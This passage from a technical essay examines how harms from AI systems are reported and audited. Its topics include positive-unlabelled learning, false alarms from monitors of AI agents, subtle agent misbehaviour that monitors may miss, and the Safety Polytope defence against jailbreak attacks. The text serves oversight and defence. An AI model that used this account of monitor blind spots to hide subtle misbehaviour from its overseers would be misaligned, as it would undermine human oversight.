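ImplicitRM's good test results do not show that it can handle users who react to some kinds of answer more than others, because Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback. They made users more likely to act when they liked an answer, then hid or restored copies at random to adjust the share of liked answers with a recorded copy, so the reactions met the SCAR assumption.

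Using ImplicitRM for harm reports is only a proposal. Harm would replace preference and reporting would replace action, so the positive, passive group would contain the unreported harms. These would probably be much rarer than the liked answers in the tests, which made up about half of each dataset.

The operator could avoid the problem with the starting guesses by fixing t at a reporting probability from an audit. In the earlier example, that probability is 0.5 for the short answers (action A) and 0.1 for the long, reassuring ones (action B). With t fixed at those values, the updates lead to the correct harm estimates of 2 percent for A and 5 percent for B.

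### False alarms from agent monitors

Companies also use automated monitors to look for harm in the records of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tested four combinations of a monitor and a set of agent records. Across the four, between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of the alarms were false. A policy trained to avoid everything that raised an alarm would therefore learn to avoid much harmless behaviour.

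Yan and colleagues wanted human reviewers to see the likely false alarms first. For each combination, they had 40 records known to be safe and a collection of unlabelled alarms. This is a PU problem with safe records as the positive class, but the known safe records did not resemble the false alarms, because the monitor had accepted the safe records and rejected the false alarms. They call this problem monitor-induced selection. A safe record that raised an alarm could not be among the 40, so no weight of the form 1/e(x) could correct the difference.

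The method first trains a classifier to tell known safe records from alarms, then uses the boundary between them to create versions of the safe records that look more like alarms. Next, it trains a model to rank safe records above alarms, but pushes down alarms that might be false less strongly. Another model combines the rankings of three such models, and a last step adjusts the order using similarities between records.

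The test set contained 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table shows how many false alarms reviewers would find if they checked the first 27, 52 or 104 alarms in each ranking. Some results are averages over three runs.

| | First 27 | First 52 | First 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.6 | 24.4 | 48.9 |
| The monitor's own score | 12 | 24 | 50 |
| Correction that assumes selection at random | 12 | 26 | 52 |
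| PULDA, the best earlier PU method | 17 | 31 | 53.3 |
| The new method | 22.7 | 37 | 65 |

The monitor's own score was no better than chance. The correction that lets selection depend on the features was barely better, as expected when the known safe records and the false alarms never overlap.

On a larger benchmark, only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false. The new method put 94 of them in the first 5 percent of its ranking, compared with 66 for PULDA. More than half of the alarms in the new method's first 5 percent were still real, so dismissing them without review would have been dangerous. Yan and colleagues intend the ranking only to decide what people review first.

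### Harms that raise no alarm

A monitor also misses harms, which creates the reverse of the selection problem. If all of an operator's confirmed harms come from reviewing alarms, a harm that raised no alarm has a reporting probability of zero. A PU method trained on the confirmed harms would mostly find the kinds of harm the monitor already catches.

A second source of reports can help only if it finds harms that the first misses. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says a system monitored tens of millions of coding records from its internal agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none in real use triggered the most severe alert. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others they had not reported.

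Capture-recapture would estimate from this overlap that the monitor had missed no incidents. But employees and the monitor may both notice conspicuous misbehaviour and overlook the subtle kind. The estimate is also uncertain if employees filed few reports. If there had been 20, the monitor could still be missing up to 14 percent of the kind of incident that employees report, at 95 percent confidence.

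A random audit of records without alarms does not depend on what employees notice, but it can easily miss very rare harms. If auditors found no harm in 3,000 such records, ten million could still include 10,000 harmful ones. An operator could also plant known violations among the records and count how many the monitor flags. This measures the monitor's sensitivity directly, but only for the kinds of violations that someone thought to plant.

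### The Safety Polytope

Some constraints apply to a language model's internal states instead of its finished answers. As a model writes, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn which of these states are safe from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their Safety Polytope is a region with flat sides, and each side k sets a limit

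φ_k · z ≤ ξ_k,

where z is a list of features calculated from the state, φ_k is a direction and ξ_k is a threshold. A state is safe if it meets every limit. If the model is about to leave the region, the method moves the state to a nearby one inside it before the model chooses its next word.

Chen and colleagues trained the polytope on prompts from the three attack methods that worked best against each model, then tested it on nine methods. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 13 to 0.3 percent for Llama2-7B, from 56 to 3 percent for Ministral-8B and from 28 to 12 percent for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack.

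These results rely on labels for both safe and unsafe examples. In a harm log, an unreported harm would be labelled safe in the training data. Let s_k = φ_k · z − ξ_k, which is positive when a state breaks limit k. A safe example adds max(0, κ + s_k) to the loss for every limit, where κ is a safety margin. An unsafe example adds max(0, κ − s_k) for only the one limit the method assigns to it. An unreported harm therefore pushes every limit outwards to include it, while a reported harm pushes only one limit inwards.

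Suppose a share q of the records with the same features carries a harm report. For the assigned side, the average loss within the margin is

(1 − q)(κ + s) + q(κ − s),

and its slope in s is 1 − 2q. If q is below one half, the loss is lowest when the state is inside the safe region. If users report a tenth of leaked card numbers, for example, q is 0.1, and the polytope would learn to treat these leaks as safe. A cost model with squared error would at least give them a cost of 0.1.

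Weighting each report by 1/e(x), as described earlier, would correct the labels on average. The polytope would then exclude only states where harm is more likely than not, which is too permissive for most budgets. To exclude states with a harm probability above 1 percent, the operator would also have to give each harm 99 times the weight of a harmless record. Chen and colleagues did not test either change.

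In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) train a separate set of limits for each of 14 categories of harm. On one model, two limits were enough for 12 of the categories, and accuracy was about 95 to 99 percent in most categories. Separate limits would let an operator see which categories have too few reports to learn from. But Uehara and colleagues also used benchmark labels, and a kind of harm nobody has reported or thought to list would still have no limit.

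### A procedure for operators

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure, but the combination is a proposal. The first step is to map how a harm comes to be labeled: who could notice it, whether they would object, where they could report it, and how the report reaches the right record. For a chatbot, the map should cover users who trust bad advice, users who want harmful help, and people outside the conversation. The map also shows where e(x) may be zero, in which case weighting the reports cannot help.

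The next step is to audit a random sample of the records that have no report or alarm. People should label at least part of the sample, because a language model may miss the same harms as the chatbot. They also need instructions to look for harm to people outside the conversation and harm that the user welcomed.

The operator then estimates e for each type of harm. Suppose the 50 reports in the chatbot log, and the 45 harms that experts found among 1,000 of the 9,950 unreported conversations, divide as follows:

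| Type of harm | Reports | Found in the audit | Estimated total | Estimated e | Plausible range of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that users notice | 40 | 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.28–0.78 |
| Bad advice that users trust | 9 | 29 | 298 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Harmful help that users want | 1 | 12 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.005–0.016 |

Most of the reports are about errors that users notice, but these errors make up only 16 percent of the harms. A cost model trained on reports alone would learn mainly about these errors.

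To fit the corrected cost, the operator could count each report 1/e times. This works reasonably well for the errors that users notice, where each report counts twice. For harmful help, a single report would stand for about 120 harms, and the model would learn whatever was unusual about that one conversation. It is better to count each reported harm once and each audited conversation 9.95 times, using the experts' label. The 12 audited cases of harmful help then represent the ones that nobody reported. The estimates of e are still useful for interpreting reports that arrive after the audit.

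The limit should apply to the upper bound on harm. If one budget covers all harms, the operator should calculate this bound from the whole audit, because adding the upper bounds for each type would be too cautious. Separate limits make sense for types of harm that matter more, but reports may be too rare to enforce them. If at most 0.5 percent of conversations may contain harmful help and e could be as low as 0.005, the limit on reports is about one in 40,000 conversations. An operator with only 10,000 conversations would have to rely on audits.

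The last step is to audit again whenever the policy changes. Suppose an update cuts the errors that users notice from 80 to 40 but raises the cases where users trust bad advice from 300 to 400. Reports would fall from 50 to about 33, while total harms would rise from 500 to 560. An operator still using the old overall reporting rate of 10 percent would estimate only about 330 harms.

Separate estimates of e for each type would give the right total as long as those probabilities stayed the same. They might change if the new version were also more persuasive, because users would then report even less of its bad advice. The operator would need a new random sample to detect this.
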